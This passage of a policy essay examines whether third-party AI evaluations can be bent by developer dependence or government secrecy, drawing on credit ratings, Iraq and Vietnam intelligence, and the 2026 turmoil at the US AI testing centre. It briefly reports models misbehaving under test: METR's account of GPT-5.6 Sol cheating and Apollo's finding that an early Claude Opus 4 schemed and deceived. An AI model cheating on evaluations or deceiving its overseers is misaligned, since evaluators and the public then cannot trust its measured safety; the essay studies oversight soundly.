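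The ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis were far worse. These securities gave investors a share of the repayments on thousands of home loans, many of them "subprime", meaning that the borrowers had poor credit. AAA, the top rating, had historically meant an expected loss below 0.05%. US Senator Carl Levin, who led an investigation of the rating agencies, reported in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010) that the agencies had since downgraded to junk 93% of the AAA subprime securities issued in 2006 and 91% of those issued in 2007.

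The investigation also found documents linking some of this to the agencies' clients. One S&P analyst complained that a new rating model was late because staff had to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share". Bankers sometimes pushed to have uncooperative analysts removed, and the agencies sometimes kept resistant analysts off later deals. A Merrill Lynch banker agreed to Moody's fees on the understanding that the agency would look for "some middle ground" on the ratings. Moody's replied that its analysis was independent of its fees. HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis* adds that, according to the Senate investigators, both agencies knew in 2006 that risky mortgages were failing but kept giving investment-grade ratings for another six months.

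Dependence was only one cause, since Levin also blames widespread mortgage fraud and rating models built on data from older, safer kinds of loans. Honest analysts using those models would have overrated many of the securities too, so we can't tell from the 93% how much the fees mattered.

Payment by issuers also can't explain the timing, since it began more than 30 years earlier. Levin quotes a journalist who wrote in 1995 that company treasurers could neither control the rating agencies nor escape them. By 2006 the agencies were earning most of their new revenue from complex securities, and the total revenue of the three largest doubled between 2002 and 2007. Moody's and S&P each rated about 10,000 mortgage securities in two years. A bank that could take its next deal to a competitor had far more influence over an agency than a company that issued an occasional bond.

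### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators resemble the credit rating agencies of 2006 in some of the ways that seem to have mattered. They have few potential clients, and each will soon have another model to test. They judge new products that have no long history of failures to learn from, often in a hurry. They can also choose a more favorable interpretation without falsifying a number.

The financial incentives are weaker in AI evaluation than they were in credit rating. Many AI evaluators are non-profits, and none has built a business on the scale of Moody's. A good rating was worth more to a bond issuer than a good evaluation is to an AI developer, because some investors, such as pension funds, could not legally hold bonds rated as junk. A developer can usually release a model without an outside evaluator's approval, so it has less reason to buy a favourable verdict, but also less to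 lose by turning away an evaluator it dislikes.

AI evaluation differs from pollution auditing and credit rating most in how far its results can be checked. The Gujarat technicians could measure the same chimney again, and mortgage defaults exposed the bad ratings within a couple of years. Other evaluators can rerun a test of an AI model's hacking ability if the developer lets them. They can also confirm that a colleague ran a deception test correctly, but this would not show how the model behaves outside the test. Repeat checks would therefore discourage false claims about a model's capabilities more than slanted claims about its dispositions.

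### The terms AI evaluators accept

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes third-party evaluation as of January 2026. Some of its authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know these arrangements firsthand. They also want companies to undergo more auditing, which several of their employers could provide.

Most evaluators have only the access any customer has. A few get a model before its release, but rarely more than a few weeks early, and they often have only days to test it. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days for tests that had previously taken months. That month, METR said it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time, using only simple software to help the model with its tasks. It thought more effort might well have produced higher scores.

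Evaluators' access to a model can be unreliable. Brundage and colleagues describe developers limiting how many questions evaluators can send, updating a model during testing, and switching to a weaker version without notice when their computers are overloaded. Any of these could unintentionally spoil a result.

Some evaluators have had more access. The American and British government institutes, METR and Apollo have seen material such as models' written reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards, or internal company documents. Apollo had even greater access during the four months it spent inside OpenAI. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) points out that groups without such relationships with developers often cannot get full access to models and training data.

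Researchers who test a public model without an invitation may also break its terms of service. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier work accusing companies of "implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers" who reveal safety flaws. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for such testing. A ban would remove the findings of the evaluators with the least reason to please the company, even if every invited evaluator reported honestly.

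Evaluators generally rely on a mix of charitable funding and payments from AI companies. METR has said that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but Hatheway notes that it receives computing credits from companies it works with. The UK institute receives about £66 million a year from the British government, so it does not need developers' money, but it still needs access to their models.

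Developers and evaluators negotiate confidential contracts that set what the evaluator may test, see and publish, so outsiders rarely learn the exact terms. System cards sometimes leave out the evaluator's name, and Google DeepMind's usually do. Bommasani and colleagues want developers to disclose how much time and access an evaluator had, whether it was paid, and what it could not reveal. METR disclosed some of this in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5. It said that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, and that METR's other published reports had no such requirement.

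Bommasani and colleagues support their proposal with the case of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation, created it with money from OpenAI, which also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch did not disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3's results and claimed that the model had solved more than 25% of the problems. Epoch later said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier.

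### Has dependence bent a finding?

These documented constraints on evaluators are serious, but none is a documented case of an evaluator changing its findings to suit a developer. In the FrontierMath case, Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and reported a score of about 10%. It suggested that OpenAI's own score might have been higher because OpenAI used more computation, a different selection of problems or a different version of the model. The secrecy misled people about who had paid for the test, but Epoch still published a figure that OpenAI could not have welcomed.

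Brundage and colleagues describe softened findings as a risk, not as something they have observed. Adan and colleagues examined 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their tests but did not control the computers, funds or models they needed never had more than partial independence. That result follows partly from the study's definition of independence, which includes whether an evaluator can keep its access. The study shows that these evaluators were exposed to pressure, but not that their findings were wrong.

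No documents like the drafts from the Vietnam dispute or the rating agencies' emails seem to have surfaced from an AI evaluator. This is only weak evidence of honesty. Senate investigators published the agencies' emails in 2010, after a financial crisis gave them reason to look, and nobody has similarly searched AI evaluators' files. An evaluator that softens its wording while drafting, as Pillar's analysts did, might also leave no document to find.

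A comparison like the one Jiang and colleagues made would be more informative. Several evaluators could test the same version of a model, some using the developer's money and computers and others using public funds, all with the same time and access. If the evaluators that depended more on the developer consistently reached milder verdicts, that would be good evidence of distortion. Comparing existing reports would work less well, because the evaluators who get on best with developers also tend to see more of the model. Their milder verdicts could reflect better information, as in the dispute over bond ratings.

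Constraints can still shape a verdict when every evaluator is honest. An executive who allows five days for testing instead of 30 makes an alarming discovery less likely. This is politicization if the executive cut the time to avoid bad news and haste if the aim was only to launch sooner, but the effect on the report is the same. Outside readers usually can't tell which it was, but if someone discloses the testing time, they can give less weight to a reassuring report produced in five days.

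### Reputation and unwelcome findings

Evaluators can reply, with good reason, that their work is worthless if people stop believing it. A non-profit with a few dozen staff has little to offer except its credibility. If a developer could dictate its findings, charities would have no reason to fund it, and its approval would soon be useless to the developer too.

Evaluators have published findings that developers would not have chosen, such as METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised the company not to release it, because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic published that advice in its own system card and released a later version that it said had largely fixed the problem.

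These examples show that evaluators who depend on developers can still criticize them publicly. They don't show how often evaluators hold something back, because readers see only published criticism. The criticism was also fairly easy for the developers to accept. METR agreed with OpenAI that Sol was below the most serious threshold, and Apollo's advice concerned a version that Anthropic did not sell. It would be stronger evidence if an invited evaluator said publicly that a developer's planned release was too dangerous and still got early access to the next model.

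The rating agencies relied on their reputations too. They had a hundred years of investors' trust to lose, and they assured Congress that they could manage the conflict of interest. Their reputations protected investors poorly because the rewards came immediately and the losses came later. When someone questioned the terms of a deal, one banker answered "IBG-YBG", short for "I'll be gone, you'll be gone". Reputation probably restrains an AI evaluator less when it judges a disposition than when it judges a capability, because a mistake about a disposition takes longer to expose.

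### The incentive to find something dramatic

Dependence on developers could make evaluators' reports too reassuring, but Leicht argues that evaluators also have reasons to produce alarming ones, and that developers may even welcome them. A finding that a model can scheme or help with a cyberattack suggests that the model is powerful. OpenAI has said that it is on the way to human-level AI, and Leicht thinks evidence of scheming and planning helps it make that case. Developers can promote such findings by choosing which evaluators get access and which results to feature in the system card.

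Journalists also reward striking examples. Leicht says a headline about a model misbehaving is almost as good when the model misbehaves 1% of the time as when it misbehaves 50% of the time. This discourages evaluators from the slow work of measuring how often a model misbehaves, although a leader deciding whether to release the model would need that number more than a striking example.

Leicht also describes a financial link that has little to do with developers. The charities that fund prominent evaluators also fund policy groups that want governments to require evaluations, so those groups are in effect campaigning for work that would go to evaluators with the same backers. Equity can create a similar interest. Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, helped draft SB 1047, a Californian AI bill, while involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells AI evaluations. Leicht says Hendrycks ultimately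 resolved the conflict, but that it had arguably lost the bill political support.

Leicht's argument is mostly about incentives. Like the argument about dependence, it lacks a documented case of an evaluator exaggerating a finding. It is also hard to reconcile with David Sacks's complaint that some tests were designed to get headlines, if Sacks meant that evaluators were working against the companies. In Leicht's account, the headlines may benefit both evaluators and companies.

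The two incentives can act on different parts of a report, so they need not cancel out. Frightening examples attract publicity, while a developer that wants to launch needs a reassuring verdict. A report that describes alarming behaviour but concludes that the overall risk is low would bring the evaluator attention and let the developer launch. METR's report on Sol has roughly this form, but an honest evaluator would have written the same report if the model did cheat a lot and was not that dangerous.

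## Does secrecy make pressure easier, or less useful?

Readers can argue with METR's verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol because METR published its figures and its reasons for distrusting them. If an evaluation is secret, readers may see only the verdict, or nothing. Outside experts then can't point out that the results also support a different reading. Nobody can compare drafts to see who changed the wording, as historians of Vietnam eventually could. Officials who summarise the evaluation in public can also drop its caveats without readers noticing.

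All this makes pressure harder to detect, but it doesn't follow that leaders will apply more of it.

### Four kinds of secrecy

Developers treat their training data and methods as trade secrets so that competitors can't copy expensive work for free. Some of this material would help outsiders judge a safety verdict. Training data, for instance, could show whether a model was trained on the test questions.

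Confidentiality agreements cover what a developer shows to an evaluator. They are useful because a company will show more to people who have promised not to repeat it. But the two sides usually sign before anyone knows what the evaluator will find, so a clause meant to protect an unreleased product can also cover an embarrassing result. The contract that kept Epoch AI from saying who had paid for FrontierMath did not protect any technical secret.

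Governments classify information to protect sources and methods, and leaking it can be a crime. A government tester might need to compare a model's answers with a real weapon design, or with what spies have learned about an enemy's hackers. Experts with a security clearance can check such work, but many depend on the government for their jobs or contracts.

Evaluators also withhold information that would help attackers, such as a flaw that a model has found in widely used software. They can disclose the flaw once someone has fixed it, but instructions for making a virus more dangerous would have to stay secret indefinitely.

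Each reason for secrecy justifies hiding only some things. A weapon design may need protection, but the number of evaluators who disagreed with the verdict and the name of the official who asked for a change rarely do. The best argument for keeping drafts private is that evaluators might soften them if they expected them to be published. That is a reason to delay publishing the drafts or to show them only to an inspector, but not to hide a dissent that survived into the final version.

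### What the public paper on Iraq left out

In early October 2002, American intelligence agencies finished the classified estimate of Iraq's weapons that members of Congress had requested. On 4 October the CIA published an unclassified paper on the same subject. In both documents the agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The government declassified the estimate's main judgements in July 2003, which made it possible to compare the two.

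| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programmes in general | "We judge that" Iraq has continued them; "we lack specific information on many key aspects" | Iraq "has continued" them; no such admission |
| Chemical weapons | The agencies have "little specific information" on the stockpile | No such admission |
| Nuclear programme | The State Department's intelligence bureau sees no "compelling case" that Iraq is making a comprehensive effort to get a bomb | "Most analysts" think Iraq is rebuilding the programme |
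| Aluminium tubes that Iraq tried to buy | The State and Energy Departments think they are probably not for enriching uranium | "Some" specialists think they are probably for conventional weapons |
| Drones | Air Force intelligence disagrees that their main purpose is to spread chemical or biological agents, and suggests reconnaissance | "Most analysts" think one drone is probably meant to spread biological agents |
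| Biological attack | A list of ways Iraq could deliver the agents | The same list, with "including potentially against the US Homeland" added |

A careful reader of the public paper could tell from "most analysts" that a minority disagreed, but not who they were or why. The Energy Department employed the government's leading experts on enriching uranium, and the Air Force presumably knew a good deal about drones. Readers who knew that these were the doubters might have taken the doubts more seriously. The agencies had also listed the questions on which they had low confidence, such as whether Saddam Hussein would share weapons with al-Qaeda if he were desperate, but the public paper omitted that list.

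The US Senate's intelligence committee concluded in 2004 that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public. Pillar, who helped produce the public paper, later told the PBS programme *Frontline* that the paper was meant to strengthen the case for war and that he regretted his role.

Members of Congress could read the doubts in the full classified estimate, but the Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past its summary. On 7 October, after Senator Bob Graham pressed for more disclosure, the CIA released a few of the missing judgements. One was that Iraq seemed, for the time being, to be avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States. Congress still voted to authorise the war a few days later.

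Both documents contained the most serious error, the claim that Iraq had stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Restoring every caveat would not have corrected that error, but it would have shown the public how little evidence the agencies had.

### Why a secret verdict may not be worth bending

If leaders distort assessments because they need them to win public support, as Rovner holds, they gain little from distorting one that stays secret. They can ignore it with little consequence, as Johnson's officials ignored the Vietnam estimates of 1964. An executive who privately receives a verdict of "high risk" can also ignore it, but if the company has to publish the verdict, the executive has a reason to care about the result. Openness could therefore increase the pressure on evaluators even as it makes that pressure easier to detect.

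This argument works for verdicts that stay secret, but many do not. Pillar points out that classified judgements affect public debate when they leak, when officials base public statements on them, or when they influence what legislators say in public. A leader who expects any of these has a reason to change the wording beforehand. An AI company's internal verdict could also come out through a former employee or a lawsuit. Even a verdict that stays secret can be useful for persuading a small audience, such as a board of directors.

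The argument also applies better to direct pressure than to indirect pressure. John McCone sent back the pessimistic draft on Vietnam even though nobody was about to quote it in public. Evaluators who want to please an executive can likewise send back a pessimistic draft of a document that only the executive will read.

### Public conclusions, secret evidence

A leader can also publish the conclusion and keep the evidence secret. Intelligence then supplies what Pillar calls hard facts "from sources that skeptics may find difficult to question", and it can make a choice look like a necessity. The public assumes that the intelligence agency endorses the leader's whole case. The agency may privately think that the leader has drawn the wrong conclusion from its facts, but it is not authorized to dispute the leader in public.

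How much a reader should learn from such a conclusion depends on trust. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a discovery poses an urgent threat, and an agency then announces that it doesn't. An honest agency would say this 90% of the time if there were no urgent threat, and mistakenly say it 10% of the time if there were one. An honest agency is therefore nine times as likely to make the announcement when there is no urgent threat, so the reader's estimate should fall from 20% to about 3%.

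But suppose there is an even chance that the agency would have made the same announcement whatever the evidence showed. It would then reassure people 95% of the time when there is no threat and 55% of the time when there is one. The announcement is only about 1.7 times as likely without a threat as with one, so the reader's estimate of the chance of a threat should fall only from 20% to about 13%. If the evidence were public, other experts could check it, and the reader would have to rely less on guessing whether the agency is honest.

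A leader therefore gains most from a slanted conclusion when the audience trusts the agency to be honest but cannot check its evidence. Westmoreland's television appearance and Powell's speech on Iraq both fit this pattern, whereas Kennedy's administration could publish its photographs of Cuba. Withholding evidence is only a faint sign that it is weak, because an agency may also withhold strong evidence to protect a spy.

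Publishing a conclusion can also make it harder to correct. Rovner argues that pressure ties analysts to a predetermined answer, so they stop learning from new information. Even an honest agency would find it more embarrassing to reverse a public reassurance than to revise a private note.

### The White House testing framework

President Trump's order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced AI models. Under the order, companies could give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August and arranged to brief companies on it three days later. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that day that the White House would not say whether it would publish the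 document.

The government may keep details of the framework secret even if they are unclassified, according to a White House official cited in tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, which relays reporting by Axios. The White House was most protective of the criteria for deciding which models the framework covers and the methods for judging their hacking abilities. It planned to share these only with the developers and researchers who needed them.

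On 10 September CBS News reported that the framework was still confidential. The public did not know its standards, and participants did not have to release results or even disclose that they had taken part. The White House does not appear to have published it since.

Examiners often have good reason to keep a test secret, because people who have seen the questions can prepare for them. That reason fits this case badly, because the companies whose models the government will test are the ones allowed to see the criteria. A better reason is that hostile hackers could learn from the methods which abilities the government considers most dangerous, or which ones it can't yet measure. This would justify withholding the details of particular tests, but it is harder to see how it would justify hiding the rule for deciding which models to test, or the names of the people who can change that rule.

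Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether officials are applying it consistently. Officials could treat a score as acceptable for one company's model and alarming for another's. Each company would know how the government had treated its own model, but it might not know how competitors' models were treated, and it might have signed an agreement not to discuss its own case. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants the document published, and that developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview. Semafor noted that companies that weren't briefed would have to decide whether to join a scheme they had not read.

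If Rovner is right, leaders will probably have little reason to distort results that also stay secret. But since publication is optional, officials or companies can wait to see a result before deciding whether to announce it. If the government tested ten models and announced only the six that did well, all six announcements would be true, but nobody outside could calculate the failure rate without knowing how many models it had tested. This cherry-picking would leave the evaluators' findings unchanged, unless they learned from it which findings were welcome.

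No published evidence shows that the White House has used the framework in any of these ways. The framework's secrecy creates an opportunity for politicization, and would also make it hard for outsiders to find out if politicization had occurred.

### A reassurance about encryption

On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint statement about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps private data unreadable to outsiders. American AI companies had recently told the government about discoveries that affected the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies assessed, "in consultation with these technology companies", that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography.

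The agencies published a conclusion without the evidence for it. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA did not say which systems were affected or exactly what the companies had discovered. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that he had been briefed. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes him as writing: "Yes, it's a big deal. No, we can't give you all the details yet."

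People quickly drew opposite messages from the announcements. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) opened with the government's warning that AI models were getting closer to cracking the encryption that modern life depends on. The NSA added to the confusion the same day with a separate release that described the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, as a "significant threat" (CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*). Quantum computers, still largely experimental, could in theory break much of today's encryption.

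ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* presents this as a disagreement between the NSA and the rest of the government. But it also quotes Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, who thinks the two statements address different questions, one about what attackers can break today and the other about attackers who are collecting encrypted data now to read years later.

Povolny is probably right, because the statement denies only a threat that is both "immediate and widespread." It would be true if there were no threat, if the threat were immediate but limited to a few systems, or if it would reach almost every system but not for another ten years. These possibilities call for very different responses, and a reader can't tell from the statement which one the agencies had in mind.

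The statement also promotes the administration's policies and praises the "unprecedented level of partnership" it was building with AI companies. On 3 December, according to CNA, members of Trump's AI task force met six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the White House announced that everyone had "reiterated the government's assessment". The companies' support adds little independent confirmation, because the government had consulted AI companies when making the assessment, and they have an interest in keeping the public calm about their products.

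None of this shows that anyone slanted the assessment. The agencies paired it with a call to replace vulnerable encryption quickly, which would be odd if they only wanted to calm people down. They also had a legitimate reason to be vague, since naming a weakened algorithm would tell attackers where to look.

Outsiders can learn a little from the NSA's advice to its own side. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agency suggests a stronger version of RSA, one of the most common encryption systems, as a stopgap for classified and military networks where operators can't upgrade yet. The NSA probably wouldn't recommend this if it knew someone could break that version. This is better evidence than the reassurance itself, because bad advice would endanger the government's own secrets.

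### Evidence that outsiders could check

Two days before the statement, Anthropic published four papers based on cryptographic results from an unreleased version of Claude, together with the evidence for those results. For the previous two weeks, rumours had spread that AI had secretly broken widely used encryption, including false claims about RSA. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, explains that one of the papers describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack two encryption standards designed to resist such machines. The other three support the security of that type of encryption.

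Anthropic had a reason to play down the danger, but it had shown the work to outside cryptographers before publication, and others could now read the papers and judge for themselves. According to The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*, a group of 21 leading cryptographers judged that the work "falls far short" of breaking the standards. Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, agreed that it posed no immediate danger and said there had therefore been little reason to keep it secret for so long. In this case secrecy seems to have encouraged alarm, which faded once experts could read the mathematics.

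Anthropic's papers may be part of the evidence behind the government's statement, but probably not all of it. Matishak and Martin write that it was unclear whether the agencies had this research in mind. The NSA referred to discoveries by several companies, and its guidance did not change the standards Anthropic had studied. Neither the agencies nor the other companies appear to have published anything further that would let outsiders check the assessment.

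They may not do so for years. Trump's order on encryption gives agencies until 2030 and 2031 to upgrade their most important systems, and until 2035 to finish. Even then, data that attackers had already copied would still have the old protection, so publishing a way to break it could expose that data. The agencies could show the evidence to outside cryptographers in confidence, as Anthropic did, and let them publish their own verdict.

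This would work less well for a verdict about a model's dispositions, because experts can't check such a verdict line by line, as cryptographers check a mathematical argument. Publishing the transcripts of a deception test could still show that a caveat had been left out.

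## What happened to the US government's AI testing centre?

In April 2026, White House officials reportedly forced out the new director of the US government's AI testing centre after four days. In June they reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, and by November its staff were reportedly answering to the White House. Control over staff, publications and reporting lines would help leaders who wanted to shape the centre's findings. But having that control does not mean officials used it to change a finding, and much of what is known comes from anonymous sources.

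| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The Commerce Department founds the AI Safety Institute | Public record |
| June 2025 | The commerce secretary renames it CAISI and changes its mission | Official announcement |
| September 2025 | CAISI publishes an evaluation of China's DeepSeek models | Official publication |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns leaves after four days as director | Commerce confirmed that it chose someone else; the reason comes from anonymous sources |
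| May 2026 | CAISI announces testing agreements, then removes the announcement | The removal was visible; the White House's role comes from anonymous sources |
| June 2026 | Officials tell CAISI to stop publishing assessments | Anonymous sources; the White House neither confirmed nor denied it |
| July 2026 | Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigns | Commerce confirmed it without giving a reason |
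| October 2026 | The White House plans to take in three senior officials from the centre, now called CAISSI | One unnamed White House official |
| November 2026 | News emerges that staff have been reporting informally to a White House office | Two anonymous former officials |

### A new mission

The Commerce Department set up the original institute at President Joe Biden's direction. When Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it, he complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). He wanted the centre to "evaluate and enhance" American AI while keeping it secure. The centre would also study how foreign systems might affect American interests (ASME, *Commerce Department Launches New Center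 to Guide AI Standards and Security*).

An elected government is entitled to change an agency's priorities. But under its new mission the centre had to both judge American AI and help it succeed, a milder version of Arthur Andersen's conflict of interest as both auditor and adviser to Enron. Many people expected the centre to drop safety work in favour of speeding up AI. It kept testing models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

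### Testing Chinese models

On 30 September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses the centre, announced the results. In the announcement, Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said the report was clear that "American AI dominates".

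Lutnick's job includes promoting American business, so he had an obvious interest in the evaluation's result. The evaluation also covered cost, a commercial measure unrelated to whether a model is dangerous, and adoption, which matters to safety only because a flaw does more harm in a widely used model. Outsiders have reason to be suspicious when a government compares its own country's products with a rival's and a cabinet member announces the winner, even if every number is right.

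But the centre has since published comparisons that are less flattering to American models. In May 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro trailed the best American models by about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July it assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall capabilities as similar to those of an American model released about six months earlier, and its hacking abilities as similar to those of one released about four months earlier. Staff who only wanted to please Lutnick would have had little reason to publicise such a small lead.

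Later in July the centre and UK AISI tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Lutnick promptly announced that Kimi K3 remained behind the leading American models. He was probably right, since Moonshot itself said its model trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, as Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported. Models like Kimi K3 are easier for outsiders to check than most, because their developers let anyone download them.

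The timing of publication is harder to check. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that the centre tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results then stayed inside the government. The delay may have had an innocent cause, such as the change of administration that month. But the centre didn't publish its first report on DeepSeek until September, alongside Lutnick's announcement of an American victory.

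### The director who lasted four days

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, became the centre's director on Monday 20 April 2026. Anonymous sources told the Washington Post that the White House pushed him out that Thursday. According to Slashdot's summary of the Post's story, *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, and some senior people in the White House had not known about his selection. The Commerce Department told Mitchell only that it had decided to move in a different direction. It replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

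The administration was then in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

One legitimate concern about Burns was that, having just left Anthropic, he might not judge its models impartially. But Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock to take the job, which would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest. Ball thought it was obvious that Burns had lost the job because of his association with Anthropic.

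Burns was probably not removed as punishment for a finding, because he had hardly had time to produce one that anyone disliked. His removal could still have affected later findings indirectly, because staff who saw him go might have hesitated to write anything that seemed friendly to Anthropic. That would push assessments of Anthropic's models towards alarm. Nobody has reported that this happened.

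### The order to stop publishing

In early May the centre announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. White House officials then had it take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on AI. This account comes from anonymous sources in a Wall Street Journal story, which Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

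Trump signed the order on 2 June. It required the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. A week later the Journal reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. The centre could still test models and share results inside the government.

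The Journal's sources described a fight over who would control testing, not over a particular result. Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted evaluations to give more weight to security. Other officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. OpenAI wanted the centre to keep its powers. David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser but still advised the White House, warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow American companies. A White House spokeswoman responded by praising Cairncross and saying that the whole administration was working closely together.

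On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let the centre publish as much as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). His letter cites the Journal's story, so it does not independently confirm that story. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House, wrote to the Commerce Department about the centre on 13 August. The Associated Press dates Congress's questions to August, but Budd asked his in June.

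The centre still publishes some work, despite reports that it stopped. In July it released assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and under its new name it has issued guidance on handling incidents that occur while developers train and test models. But it does not appear to have published an assessment of an American model since the order.

That pattern suits an administration that wants to advertise an American lead, but it may also reflect how the centre gets access to models. American developers give it unreleased models and confidential information under voluntary agreements, whereas it can test Z.ai's model without permission because Z.ai has made it freely available. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, so the public sees only a small part of its work either way.

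### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. Accounts differ on how far the restrictions went. Straight Arrow News mentions only foreign users, but NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* describes the models as blocked, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* refers to one being taken offline. Lutnick lifted the restrictions nearly three weeks later, saying Anthropic had dealt with the government's safety concerns.

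The centre exists to inform decisions like this one. Its staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly had a briefing on what it could do. Transformer nevertheless concludes that the tests had little influence. It describes a competition to influence the president among Sacks, Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Politico named seven officials who took part in the White House's first discussions about Mythos, none of whom worked at the centre.

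Fall later held technical meetings with Anthropic, and Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* relays a Politico report that he was behind talks with the company's executives about restoring access. But according to Transformer, it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring it. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Bessent had been worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector.

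If Transformer is right, this was neglect, because officials had an assessment and decided on other grounds. Outsiders can't be sure, because the government has not published the tests. The results might have been alarming enough to justify the restrictions, and Anthropic might then have fixed the problem. Or they might have been unremarkable, and officials hostile to Anthropic might have acted anyway.

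Lutnick said publicly that Anthropic had addressed the concerns, but no public evidence supported his statement. None of these accounts mentions him citing a finding from the centre. He could easily have cited the centre to give his statement more authority, as he did with DeepSeek.

The centre's staff would also have found it hard to work out which answer to give. A finding that Mythos was dangerous would have supported the government's position when it imposed the restrictions, but embarrassed the government when it lifted them. The leaders also disagreed with one another.

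### Moving closer to the White House

Fall resigned on 20 July after three months in the job, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over temporarily. The Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*, but the post was still vacant in early November. The White House also left the centre off the list of participants in Gold Eagle, a programme it launched in July to coordinate reports of security flaws.

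On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". "Super Intelligence" is his preferred term for AI, which an executive order he signed in late September told agencies to use, and it appears in the centre's latest name. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads the group, which has 120 days to make recommendations, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Trump also named the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's research chief as members, but nobody from the testing centre.

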